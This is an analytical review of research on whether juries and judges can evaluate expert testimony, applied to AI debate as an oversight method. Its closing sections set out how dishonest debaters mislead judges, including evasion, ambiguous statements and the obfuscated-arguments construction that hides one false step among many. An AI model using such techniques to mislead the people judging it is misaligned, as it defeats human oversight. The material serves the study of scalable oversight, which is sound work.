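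Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested this idea with 54 mock jurors in New Jersey. The jurors watched a one-hour video of a lawsuit by a man who blamed his cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs. Each side had one scientific expert. The researchers varied the credentials of the plaintiff's expert and the complexity of his language. He had either degrees from famous universities and 45 articles on cancer, or a respectable but modest career. In the simple version, he said the chemicals had caused liver disease in several kinds of animal. In the complex version, he spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the two versions conveyed the same information. The defence expert was always eminent and hard to follow.

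When the testimony was complex, 91% of jurors sided with the plaintiff if his expert was eminent and 64% if the expert was not. When it was simple, the figures were 64% and 83%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Each group had only 12 to 16 people, and the evidence for an effect on verdicts is weaker than Cooper and colleagues state. They report a probability of .001 that chance alone would produce the difference between 91% and 64%. Those percentages correspond to about 11 jurors out of 12 and 10 out of 16, and the same test applied to those counts gives a probability of about .18.

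Jurors' estimates of the probability that PCBs had caused the illness are a more sensitive measure and provide better support. With complex testimony, the average was 96% for the eminent expert and 49% for the modest one. With simple testimony, the averages were 53% and 70%. The eminent expert was much more convincing when he was harder to understand. Jurors answered about seven out of ten factual questions correctly, with no difference between the groups, so they could apparently remember what an expert had said without being able to judge it.

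The experiment shows what jurors relied on, but because the content of the testimony never varied, it does not show that they reached worse decisions when the testimony was complex. Credentials are a reasonable guide, since an eminent scientist is probably right more often than an obscure one. But they don't help jurors choose between two experts who both have them, or help a judge choose between two AI debaters that are copies of one model. The judge would have to rely on some other cue, such as fluency or confidence.

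Schweitzer (2016), in *Communicating Forensic Science*, found a similar reliance on the witness in a much larger project for the US Department of Justice. In Phoenix, Arizona, 876 people in groups of six to eight watched a trial video of 35 to 40 minutes and then deliberated. The case depended on either a bitemark or a fingerprint. Two of the three experiments varied whether the expert's technique had passed scientific testing or had never been tested, but this made no overall difference to the jurors. In the first experiment, the expert's experience had the most effect on how jurors viewed the evidence, although it did not directly change their verdicts. Research in many fields finds that experience is more closely associated with confidence than with accuracy.

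Individual jurors were over three times as likely to convict when the expert said that the defendant was definitely the source of the mark than when the expert called it merely consistent with him. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a definite match is a stronger claim, but the worry is that jurors accepted it on the expert's word. When the expert admitted that errors were possible, jurors became less confident in the bitemark and, oddly, slightly more confident in the fingerprint, probably because they had arrived with different beliefs about the two techniques.

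An expert's success can make jurors trust them less. In *The "Hired Gun" Effect*, Cooper and Neuhaus (2000) found in three experiments that mock jurors neither liked nor believed experts who testified often and for high pay. This is another short cut, since a well-paid witness may be right. Short cuts can therefore protect jurors as well as mislead them, depending on whether the cue is related to the truth.

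### What defenders of juries reply

Mock trials leave out much of what helps a real jury. Many participants read a short transcript or watch an hour of video, while a real trial may spend days on the same evidence. Cooper and colleagues' mock trial had no cross-examination, and its jurors decided alone. With more time and discussion, real jurors might notice flaws that a mock juror misses.

There is some evidence that deliberation helps. In one of Schweitzer's experiments, forensic evidence in the defendant's favour had little influence on jurors at first, but after deliberation it influenced them nearly as much as the expert's certainty did. Hans and her collaborators tested mock jurors' understanding of DNA evidence before and after deliberation, and found that jurors with less formal education gained the most. But deliberation did not lead Schweitzer's jurors to pay more attention to whether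 a technique had passed scientific testing.

Hans also cites a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may put questions to witnesses. Only 5.8% of the 257 questions they asked experts concerned credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. But questions are an imperfect guide to what decides a vote, because jurors have no need to ask about credentials that the expert has usually just recited. In recordings of their deliberations, the jurors who understood the evidence best tended to have the most influence, so the capability gap that matters may be between the expert and the best-informed juror.

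Hans also replies that jurors need to understand the evidence only well enough to apply it to the case, not as a scientist would. This is often true, but the reply is weaker when the dispute is about whether the expert's method works, because jurors in these experiments most often went wrong on that question.

The experiments are also artificial in ways that make the jurors' task easier. The researchers choose flaws they can describe in a few lines, and the testimony usually contains the information an attentive reader would need to spot them. A real expert with something to hide could leave that information out. The witnesses also follow a script, so the opposing expert cannot try a different explanation when jurors look confused, and the misleading expert cannot adapt either. AI debaters in training adjust to whatever persuades the judge. The results may therefore underestimate how well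 ordinary juries do and overestimate how well judges would do against a skilled deceiver who can adapt.

### Easy and difficult problems

Trial simulations rarely vary how hard the question is or how able the jurors are. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) varied both by replacing the trial with maths problems. Students had a minute to answer each two-choice problem, taken from the SAT, an American university entrance test. They earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one and could leave a problem blank without losing money. For each problem, the experimenters picked two students at random to act as experts and showed them the correct answer. One expert earned money when the other students answered correctly, and the second earned money when they answered incorrectly. Everybody knew that the experts had opposite interests, but the students answering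 the problem did not know which expert was on their side.

This set-up resembles AI debate more closely than a mock trial does. The two experts have the same information, one gains only if the other loses, and the judge has to decide whom to believe. In the simplest version, each expert only announced an answer. In another, the experts also gave reasons and replied to each other, taking up to three turns each, and the students read a transcript. In other versions, experts paid a fine for lying, or the experimenters checked what they said and replaced any false answer with the true one. They checked either every time or, depending on the roll of a die, half of the time.

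Boudreau and McCubbins classed a problem as difficult if fewer than half of the students who worked alone got it right. The table gives their estimates of what a student earned per problem, in cents. One estimate is slightly above the maximum of 50 because the estimates come from a statistical model.

| | Easy problems | Difficult problems |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 29 | 2 |
| Experts announce answers | 25 | 13 |
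| Experts exchange reasons | 45 | 12 |
| $1 fine for lying | 44 | 36 |
| $15 fine for lying | 53 | 40 |
| Certain verification | 45 | 38 |
| 50% chance of verification, no fine | 50 | −9 |

A student who answered every problem would be right 95% of the time if they earned 45 cents on average, and 62% of the time, not far above guessing, if they earned 12 cents. So after an exchange of reasons, students were almost always right on easy problems but still often wrong on difficult ones.

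Without experts, students fell 21 cents short of a perfect score on easy problems and 48 cents short on difficult ones, so it is fairer to compare the share of that gap each arrangement closed. The exchange of reasons closed about three-quarters of the gap on easy problems but only about a fifth on difficult ones. Guaranteed verification of the answer closed about three-quarters on both.

Boudreau and McCubbins suggest two reasons. Students may have been unable to follow the experts' reasoning on difficult problems, or the exchange may have turned into accusations of lying. In either case, the students would face the problem that Learned Hand described.

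The table may understate how much reasons helped students on difficult problems. In an earlier paper on the same experiments, which had 324 participants, Boudreau and McCubbins reported that when the experts exchanged reasons, the hostile expert always lied and the friendly one always told the truth, so students always faced a disagreement. When the experts only announced answers, the hostile expert sometimes told the truth. Students who heard the same answer twice tended to trust it, and they were usually right. Some of the 13 cents that students earned on difficult problems in that version probably came from cases where the experts agreed, while all of the 12 cents they earned with reasons came from cases where the experts disagreed.

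Fines worked well on difficult problems. Even a $1 fine was enough, although a hostile expert could gain up to $5.50 by misleading everyone. But the experimenters could impose fines only because they had the answer key. A court can punish an expert for a proven lie, but not for sincere faith in a bad method, and nobody can prove a lie about a question that nobody can check. Certain verification, which does for these problems roughly what a proof checker does for a theorem, has the same limitation.

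The version with a 50% chance of verification and no fine suggests that a weak safeguard can do harm. On difficult problems, students lost money and did worse than those who had no experts. The experts lied about as often as they did without verification, and students may have trusted them more because of the verification. This estimate is shaky, however. When Boudreau and McCubbins added a fine for experts caught lying, earnings on difficult problems rose to 43 cents with a $1 fine but only 14 cents with a $2 fine. A larger fine has no obvious reason to work so much worse, so chance probably affected these results.

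The students' skill mattered less than the difficulty of the problems. Boudreau and McCubbins split the students into halves by SAT mathematics score. The weaker half rose from 9 cents without experts to 27 cents when experts exchanged reasons, and the stronger half rose from 16 to 34, so both gained 18 cents and the gap stayed at 7. Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that exchanging reasons closed the gap, but their figures do not support this, because the gap lost statistical significance only because the estimate was less precise. The figures suggest that weaker judges gained as much from the argument as stronger ones. However, the range of skill was narrow, as some students in the weaker half had scored higher than 86% of test-takers nationally.

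Greater skill may also help less than it does in mathematics, where people have no stake in the answer. On other questions, skilled people can use their ability to defend what they already believe. Hans cites research in which people with more scientific knowledge were more biased when they assessed evidence about climate change.

These results only partly support the premise that detecting misleading argument depends on the size of the capability gap. The experts were ordinary students who were no better than the others at searching or persuading, and their only advantage was having seen the answer. A harder problem widened the gap only by making the other students less able to work out the answer themselves. The exchange of reasons still lost most of its value, even though neither side had a clever deceiver.

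The mock trials fit this pattern more loosely. Jurors notice missing control groups more often than confounds or unreliable tests, and a missing control group seems the simplest of these flaws. But nobody has ranked the flaws by difficulty independently of how often jurors miss them, so the comparison is partly circular. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, complex language led jurors to rely less on the content of the testimony and more on the expert's credentials, but it could not measure jurors' accuracy.

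With only two levels of difficulty, the results show that performance falls on harder problems, but not whether it falls steadily or collapses beyond some threshold, as Irving and Askell suspected it might. On difficult problems, students who read the experts' reasons still did somewhat better than students who worked alone. If the decline is steady, argument might therefore continue to help a little at wider gaps between experts and judges. If there is a threshold, the results for difficult SAT problems may already be close to it, and judges of superhuman debaters would be far beyond it.

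## Evidence from real trials

Real trials avoid the artificiality of mock trials, but researchers rarely know the right verdict. In *Up to the courts*, Skene (2018) describes a firearms examiner who told a federal judge in 2008 that his error rate was zero. When the judge asked how that was possible, the examiner answered that "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". The convictions are not evidence of his accuracy, because his testimony may have produced them.

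Researchers can partly get around this problem in three ways. They can read the trial records of people whom DNA tests later cleared. Those verdicts were certainly wrong, but such trials are unusual, and the group contains no correct verdicts for comparison. Researchers can also count appeals, which are available for ordinary cases, although a losing party may appeal a correct decision or accept a wrong one. They can also ask the presiding judge in a jury trial what verdict he or she would have given. If the judge and jury disagree, one of them must be wrong, but the comparison does not show which.

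Scholars have disagreed for decades about whether juries can evaluate expert testimony. *A Non-Romantic View of Expert Testimony* (LaRue and Caudill, 2004) describes a symposium at which some speakers argued that judges should screen experts strictly because jurors struggle with complex cases and statistics. Others replied that there is "no evidence that juries are incompetent to evaluate expert testimony". That reply is weaker than it sounds, because evidence of competence and evidence of incompetence are equally hard to gather from real verdicts.

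### Agreement between judges and juries

In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel collected judges' views on the verdicts in more than 3,500 American criminal trials. The National Center for State Courts repeated the study in 2000 and 2001 with far fewer trials, held in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and Maricopa County, Arizona. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, by Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues, reports essentially the same rate of agreement between judges and juries in both sets of cases.

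Judge and jury agreed in 80% of the older cases and 77% of the newer ones, excluding trials in which the jury could not reach a verdict. But judges and juries both convict most defendants, so they would agree 62% of the time even if their decisions were unrelated. In most disagreements, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted.

Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, worked out what these rates imply about accuracy. Suppose that judge and jury are each right with probability *p*, and that one's mistakes are unrelated to the other's. They agree when both are right, which has probability *p*², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *p*)². If *A* is the rate of agreement, then:

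*A* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so *p* = ½(1 + √(2*A* − 1))

An agreement rate of 77% gives a jury accuracy of 87%, and a rate of 80% gives 89%. Spencer uses the higher of two possible solutions. The lower one, 13% for the newer cases, also satisfies the equation because two deciders who are each right 13% of the time agree as often as two who are each right 87% of the time.

Even if that choice is correct, the accuracy estimates are probably too high. A judge and jury hear the same witnesses and find the same cases difficult, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which raises their rate of agreement without making either more accurate. If shared mistakes add 14 percentage points to agreement in the newer cases, the estimate of the jury's accuracy falls to 76%. It also falls if judges are more accurate than juries, which Spencer considers plausible.

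Judge and jury can make the same mistake, so their rate of agreement cannot show how often an expert misleads both of them. If 100 trials depended on a worthless forensic technique that both believed in, judge and jury would agree every time, and the formula would put their accuracy at 100%.

Spencer fitted a more detailed model to the newer cases, using judges' and jurors' ratings of how strong the evidence was. It estimated that juries were right in 83% to 85% of cases and judges in 87% or 88%. In one version, juries convicted 25% of the defendants who were not guilty and acquitted 14% of the guilty. Judges would have convicted 37% of those who were not guilty and acquitted 2% of the guilty. These estimates are rough, with a standard error of 7 percentage points on the 25% and 9 points on the 37%. The model also assumes that strong but false evidence does not lead judge and jury into the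 same error. The cases do not represent American trials in general, because the organisers picked Los Angeles and Washington for their high rates of juries failing to reach verdicts.

Judges and juries agree much more often when the evidence is clear. Spencer cites a reanalysis of some of the 1950s cases, in which judge and jury agreed in 614 of the 675 cases that the judge thought clear, but in only 307 of the 516 that the judge thought close. The simple formula, applied to those counts, gives a jury accuracy of up to 95% in clear cases and 72% in close ones. This drop does not show that juries do worse as the capability gap widens, because a close case is one with finely balanced evidence and may involve nothing technical. The studies also do not separate trials that depended on an expert from trials that depended on, say, an eyewitness.

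### Invalid testimony in wrongful convictions

Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, looked for the trial transcripts of 156 people cleared by DNA tests whose trials had included forensic testimony. They found and read 137 in which the prosecution had called a forensic analyst. In 82 of these trials, or 60%, an analyst gave invalid testimony, meaning a conclusion that the data did not support. The 72 analysts responsible came from 52 laboratories, medical practices and hospitals in 25 states, so the problem was not confined to a few rogue experts.

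At Gary Dotson's 1979 rape trial, for example, the prosecution's analyst testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which only 11% of white people have. The figure was correct, but the victim also had type B blood, and the sample contained her fluids as well. All the type B substances could have come from her and hidden the man's type, so any man could have left the semen. The analyst should have told the jury that the test excluded nobody. Jurors could have followed this point if someone had explained it, so the gap between them and the analyst was bounded.

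Invalid testimony appeared in 57 of the 100 trials with blood-group evidence and 25 of the 65 with hair comparison, but in only 1 of the 13 with fingerprints. The trials were mostly for rape, and most of the convictions date from the 1980s, so these proportions cannot be applied to criminal trials generally. Garrett and Neufeld do not claim that the invalid testimony caused the convictions, because there was nearly always other evidence against the defendant.

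### The FBI's review of hair comparison

A much larger review looked at a single technique, the comparison of hairs under a microscope. Examiners compare more than 20 features of two hairs and decide whether the hairs are consistent with each other. Nobody knows how many people share a given set of features, so an examiner can say that a hair might have come from the defendant, but not that it did or how likely that is.

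In 2012, after DNA tests had cleared three men convicted with the help of FBI hair examiners, the FBI agreed to review its examiners' past testimony. It worked with the Justice Department, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers and the Innocence Project. According to *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023), the FBI started with more than 20,000 cases involving hair comparison. It kept about 3,000 from before 2000 in which the comparison had linked a convicted defendant to the crime and nobody had tested the hair's DNA. Which of these the reviewers examined seems to have depended largely on whether a transcript or laboratory report was available.

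NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) reported the partners' first results. By then the FBI had reviewed about 500 cases, including 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony had counted against the defendant. The testimony contained errors in 257 of those trials, or 96%. Of the 28 examiners, 26 had made erroneous statements in testimony or in a written report. By 2018, the reviewers had found errors in 450 of 484 transcripts, or 93%.

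The reviewers looked for three errors. An examiner might imply that a hair could have come only from the defendant, or give a probability for the match without data to support it. Some examiners also cited the thousands of hairs they had compared over their careers as if that experience showed that a match was reliable.

About half of the 1,729 written reports that the FBI reviewed contained errors, a much lower rate than for testimony. Cole and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that examiners wanted to win at trial or felt pressure from prosecutors. That would be worrying for AI debate, which also rewards winning. But the difference could also arise because testimony is longer than a report, which gives more chances to make a mistake, or because many of the reports came from cases that ended in guilty pleas. Comparing reports and testimony from the same cases would help to separate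 these explanations.

The 96% figure is the share of transcripts that contained erroneous testimony. It does not measure how many verdicts were wrong, and many of the defendants may have been guilty. The FBI has not released the transcripts or the names of the cases, so outside researchers cannot check how the reviewers classified what examiners said.

State and local examiners seem to have been more careful. Cole and colleagues applied the FBI's criteria to 99 cases in which such an examiner had linked a hair to a defendant who was later exonerated, and found errors in only 39%. In the other cases, the examiner typically stayed within the criteria, for example by calling the hairs "similar" or "consistent". Cole and colleagues suspect that juries give hair evidence too much weight however modestly an examiner describes it. This is plausible, but exonerations alone can't establish it. Without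 a matching set of acquittals, we don't know how often juries heard the same words and were not persuaded.

### Whether anyone answered the expert

When a jury convicts after misleading testimony, it may have heard a competent opponent explain the flaw and convicted anyway, or it may never have heard about the flaw. Only the first case is direct evidence about a debate between equally skilled opponents.

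Most of the trials that Garrett and Neufeld read had no such opponent. Defence lawyers rarely questioned analysts about their invalid claims, and the defence called its own expert in only 19 trials. One reason is that courts often refuse to pay for an expert when the defendant cannot afford one. The joint announcement of the FBI review gives no figures for how often the defence challenged the hair examiners or called its own expert. Trials in which nobody answered the expert resemble consultancy more than debate.

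The 19 trials with defence experts are more relevant. According to Garrett and Neufeld, all of those experts testified properly, and many pointed out flaws in the prosecution's evidence, yet every trial ended in the conviction of an innocent person. Gerald Davis, for example, was convicted in West Virginia even though blood-group tests on the semen should have ruled him out. The state's analyst, Fred Zain, explained the results away by suggesting that bacteria had contaminated the sample. The defence expert testified that the semen certainly had not come from Davis, and that he would not keep his job for long if he dismissed such results as false.

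Even in these trials, the opposing experts were not evenly matched. Davis's expert received $100 for his work. In another case, Curtis McCarty's in Oklahoma, the defence expert corrected the prosecution's statistics, but he had only read its analyst's report and had run no tests himself. Two copies of an AI model would have the same abilities, although they could still have seen different evidence.

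The 19 trials also cannot show how often an opposing expert fails. If a defence expert exposes invalid testimony and the jury acquits, there is no wrongful conviction, so the trial is not in the sample. The 19 failures could have come from 20 trials with opposing experts or from 2,000. For the same reason, defence experts may be more common in trials generally than they were in these.

Cross-examination can also fail when the expert admits the limits of her evidence. Cole and colleagues quote from Dale Brison's trial for sexual assault in Pennsylvania, where the hair examiner agreed that her comparison was subjective, that other people could have similar hair, and that she did not know how many. Brison was still wrongly convicted. This resembles the mock trial in which jurors ignored a psychologist's frank admissions about her test, but Brison's jury may have relied on other evidence.

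According to Skene, questioning often fails with techniques of this sort because the crucial step is a judgement in the examiner's mind, which neither the lawyer nor the jury can inspect. Jurors must rely on the examiner's confidence and their own ideas about forensic science. Skene argues that they need the results of studies that test how often examiners are wrong, because a lay person can use an error rate. The same should be true of AI debate. If the dispute depends on a judgement that the judge cannot check, an opponent as skilled as the first debater may still have nothing to show the judge.

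Some courtroom failures would be easier to prevent in AI debate. At Drew Whitley's trial, a laboratory analyst said she could not tell whether hairs from the scene were his. In his closing argument, the prosecutor told the jury that she had said she had "no doubt". The defence objected, and the judge told jurors that he remembered her saying she could not identify the hairs, but that they should rely on their own memory. A debate judge could check the transcript to see what the debaters had said.

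### Appeals and judges trained in economics

Davis's appeal failed too. West Virginia's highest court noted Zain's explanation about bacteria and held that the scientific evidence did not conclusively show Davis was innocent. In another case that Garrett and Neufeld describe, the Mississippi Supreme Court twice rejected challenges to mistaken bitemark testimony against Kennedy Brewer, who was also innocent. Few of the first 200 people cleared by DNA tests had challenged the forensic evidence on appeal or in later proceedings, and only six had won on that ground.

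These cases show why appeals are a poor measure of error. Appeals courts usually defer to the trial judge's rulings on evidence, and they may let a conviction stand if they think a mistake made no difference to the verdict. The number of appeals is an even worse measure, because the decision to appeal also depends on the stakes and whether the loser can afford it.

One of the few studies of whether training helps judges with technical evidence nevertheless relies on appeals. Antitrust cases, which concern monopolies and other limits on competition, often require a judge to assess rival economists. In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (2011), Michael Baye and Joshua Wright studied decisions that federal district judges and administrative judges at the Federal Trade Commission made between 1996 and 2006. Parties were more likely to appeal decisions that involved complex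 economic evidence, and less likely to appeal decisions by judges with basic training in economics. Both patterns remained after controlling for the type of case, the region and the judge's political affiliation. But training was associated with a lower chance of appeal only in simpler cases.

One interpretation is that a short course narrows the capability gap between judge and experts enough for the judge to follow a simple economic argument, but the judge still depends on the experts when the argument is difficult. That would fit the premise that the size of the gap matters. It would also mean that teaching debate judges some of the subject could help when the gap is bounded but do little when it is very large.

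The findings have other possible explanations. Complex cases may attract more appeals because more money is at stake, or because a complicated decision gives lawyers more to dispute. Judges who choose to study economics may already have been better at antitrust. Parties might also hesitate to appeal a decision, right or wrong, by a judge known for understanding the subject. The study is therefore suggestive evidence about training, and it does not measure how many decisions were wrong.

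### AI in the courtroom

Courts have begun to consider evidence produced by AI, though from systems far less capable than a superhuman debater. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court heard from a financial expert who had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to check his calculation of damages but could not remember what he had asked it. The judge asked Copilot about an investment's value on three computers and got three slightly different answers. The court held that lawyers must disclose such evidence before offering it, and that courts should hold a hearing on its reliability under the *Frye* test.

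The American federal courts have considered a general rule for machine output, proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. It would apply when a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness. The output would have to meet Rule 702's reliability requirements if the same evidence would have to meet them coming from a human expert. The proposal is meant to close a gap in the existing rules, since a party might otherwise present an AI system's conclusions with no witness to question. It exempts simple scientific instruments. The rule-makers published it in August 2025 and invited comments until February 2026.

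Lawyers and judges are using AI more often. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) cites a database of 1,598 cases in which AI-drafted submissions referred to invented sources. An opponent or judge can catch these falsehoods by looking up the sources, so they are much easier to deal with than a subtle flaw in an argument. AI has also begun to decide disputes. The American Arbitration Association, which provides private dispute resolution, has launched a service in which an AI system leads and a person reviews its output. In Quebec, a court annulled an arbitrator's award that appeared to be largely the work of AI.

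Suttle and David Lillis, a computer scientist, have tested how AI judges respond to AI advocates of different strengths. They used real appeals from Ireland, England and Wales, and the United States in which at least one judge had dissented. Four language models wrote arguments for each side, and other models acted as judge. The researchers repeated this procedure 24,000 times. They assigned the advocates to sides at random, so an advocate could not do well just by getting the better cases.

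All 20 AI judges or set-ups that the researchers tested favoured some advocates over others. In a typical pairing, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Suttle notes that nobody knows whether human judges are easier or harder to sway, because the researchers did not test any.

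These results support using equally strong debaters, since a mismatch can decide a case regardless of its merits. But they cannot show that equal debaters would lead a judge to the truth, because the researchers chose cases on which experienced judges had disagreed. There was therefore no agreed right answer to compare with the AI judges' decisions.

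## Theories of competing advocates and the obfuscated-arguments problem

Economists and computer scientists have studied when two equally strong advocates will lead a weaker judge to the truth. Their results provide the best case against premise 2 of the objection, which holds that a judge's ability to detect misleading argument depends on the size of the capability gap. In some models the size of the gap makes no difference, because each advocate exposes what the other would hide, leaving the judge only something simple to check. These models rely on strict assumptions, which a long enough argument can violate.

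### Rivals who can hide facts but not forge them

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In its model, the parties can withhold evidence but cannot invent it, because the decision-maker can verify whatever they report.

Suppose a court has to set a fair price for a used car that would be worth £10,000 in ordinary condition. Four documented facts change its value. A new engine adds £2,000 and new tyres add £500, while rust takes off £1,500 and a past crash takes off £3,000, so the right price is £8,000. The seller mentions only the engine and the tyres. A naive judge, who adds up whatever she hears and never wonders what the seller has left out, would arrive at £12,500. But if the buyer knows the same four facts, he will produce the records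 of the rust and the crash. The same judge will then arrive at £8,000, even if the seller is a brilliant negotiator, because he can't refute genuine records.

A shrewder judge might not need the buyer. If she knows that sellers keep crash records, she can take the seller's silence about crashes as a bad sign and assume the worst until he proves otherwise. Milgrom and Roberts find that a decider may not need competition if she is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the subject and the parties' aims. The judge of a superhuman debater is unlikely to be well informed, since she may not know which facts exist or which of them the debater could have shown her. Sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or remove the need for this knowledge, which is why the result is encouraging for AI debate.

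Competition doesn't help reveal a fact that both parties want to hide. If a car has an illegal exhaust that would stop the sale, the buyer and seller may both keep quiet about it. For competition to help, according to Gentzkow and Kamenica, someone must want the truth known, whatever it is. AI debate is designed to meet this condition by making one debater's win the other's loss.

Researchers later asked whether a prejudiced jury would spoil the result. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes a model by Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) in which gathering evidence is like flipping a biased coin. The plaintiff shows the jury only heads, the defendant shows only tails, and every flip costs the same. The jury has to estimate how often the coin lands heads. It starts out prejudiced and naively treats the flips it sees as a random sample, yet it reaches the right estimate.

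This happens because evidence that favors the truth is easier to find. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the plaintiff needs about 1.4 flips on average to get a head, while the defendant needs about 3.3 to get a tail. In a simple version of the model, each side stops when the next item of evidence would take more effort to find than it is worth, and the jury sees heads and tails in a ratio of 70 to 30. A prejudice that works like a few imaginary flips seen before the trial doesn't change the outcome, because the litigants adjust how much evidence they present.

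Farmer and Pecorino (2000) challenged this result by giving the jury a different kind of bias, which distorts the weight of the evidence itself. In the simple version of their model, if jurors count each piece of the plaintiff's evidence twice, an evenly balanced case looks two to one in the plaintiff's favour, and the defendant cannot correct this by presenting more evidence. The same distortion appears if the jurors are fair but the plaintiff can gather evidence at half the defendant's cost. Using two copies of one AI model should remove that cost advantage. It would not remove systematic judge errors, which are predictable mistakes on certain questions that debaters can learn to steer towards.

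### Rivals who can lie or reinterpret the facts

Milgrom and Roberts's result also depends on the ban on forgery. In *Competition in Costly Talk*, Vaccari (2021) analyses two perfectly informed rivals who can misreport the facts but face a penalty that rises with the size of the lie. The decider would learn everything if lying were impossible and nothing if it carried no penalty. When the penalty is moderate, each rival sometimes tells the truth and sometimes exaggerates. A decider who hears conflicting reports knows that at least one is false but cannot always tell which, so she is sometimes misled.

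People do somewhat better than theory predicts when experts can lie without penalty. In theory, the students in the maths experiments described earlier should have ignored both experts, but *Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) found that the students benefited when both experts told the truth. An AI debater trained to win would have little reason to tell the truth as these experts did.

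Most disputes between expert witnesses are about what the facts mean. Two economists may accept the same sales figures and disagree about what sales would have been without a cartel. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision Making*, model a court that must choose between the two parties' interpretations. They find that its decisions are biased towards the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the court becomes better at telling which interpretation is more likely, or as the amount of evidence grows. In this model the decider's ability does matter, as premise 2 claims, even though both rivals make the best case they can.

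The economic case for ignoring the gap is therefore stronger when the dispute is about which facts exist than when it is about how to interpret them. Computer scientists may have an answer, which is to make the rivals break an interpretation into steps until they reach one that the judge can check.

### Narrowing an enormous argument to one step

The 2018 OpenAI paper that proposed AI debate includes a theorem about how much a weak judge can learn from two strong debaters. The theorem models the human judge as a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This limit represents a judge who can do only a reasonable amount of work.

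Such a judge working alone can answer only fairly easy questions. With one adviser, the judge can also settle questions in the class NP, such as a large sudoku, whose solutions are quick to check. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in the much larger class PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer can answer using a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. One example is who would win a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves if both sides played perfectly.

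The theorem works because a debate has the same structure as these questions. If *q* is the question, *x*₀, *x*₁ and so on are the debaters' statements, and *H* is the judge's verdict, then Alice can win if:

∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she can make a further statement, and so on, until the judge finds in her favour. By a standard result, every question in PSPACE can be put in this form, with a reasonable number of turns and a judge who runs in polynomial time. A perfect Alice therefore wins exactly when her answer is right.

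Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and her numbers must add up to seven. She says four lie between 1 and 8, which is true, and three between 9 and 16, which is false. Bob challenges the second claim. Alice now says two of the three lie between 9 and 12, and Bob challenges that. She says one of those two is either 9 or 10. When Bob challenges this too, she has to pick one, and says 9. The judge sees that 9 is 3 times 3, and Alice loses.

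The judge did some addition and checked one number. Doubling the range adds only one round, so a debate about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds. However clever Alice is, if her total is false, at least one of her two smaller numbers must be false too. Bob can trace the lie to a single number, provided he knows at each round which half contains it.

The OpenAI paper describes the theorem as an analogy, and its authors do not expect real AI systems to answer every question in PSPACE. The debaters in the theorem have unlimited computing power, so the gap between them and the judge could hardly be larger. The analogy reverses the worry about the capability gap, because Bob needs this power to find the false half each time.

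Like Milgrom and Roberts's model, the theorem requires the debate to end in something the judge can verify. In the paper's example, two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Much forensic testimony has this problem, because the decisive step is a judgement in the examiner's mind. The theorem also requires Bob to find the error, but a real Bob has limited computing power, even if he has far more than the judge.

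### Errors that neither debater can find

This limit became a practical problem when researchers tried debate with people. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reports trials from 2020 in which people debated physics problems, such as one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string, in front of human judges. The first judges, recruited online, made poor decisions, partly because some were inattentive. The researchers therefore accepted only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly, and who got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debated problems would still be hard for them.

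Dishonest debaters found several ways to mislead the judges, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules in response. Some debaters evaded questions, so the new rules required each side to state its claims before the debate moved to one disputed claim. Some debaters also made an ambiguous statement early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. With an AI debater, a developer could prevent this by saving a copy of it at the moment of the statement and letting the opponent question the copy, which would not know how the debate had continued. The debaters in these experiments were people, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead.

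They found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can locate the fatal error. The dishonest debater can build such an argument without knowing where the error is, in the following way.

Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim *F*. She picks a related claim *A* that seems about 50% likely to be true, and argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. If *A* is false, the error is in her first statement. If *A* is true, the error is in her second, because a true claim cannot imply a false one. Bob knows one of the two statements is wrong, but he can't tell which unless he can tell whether *A* is true. Alice then defends each statement with two more, using another uncertain claim each time. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 final statements, exactly one of which is false.

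To simplify slightly, suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right, and one unknown step is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. Checking 500 different steps raises that to 50%. Bob cannot direct the judge to the error, because he can honestly say only that there is one somewhere and that any particular step is probably fine.

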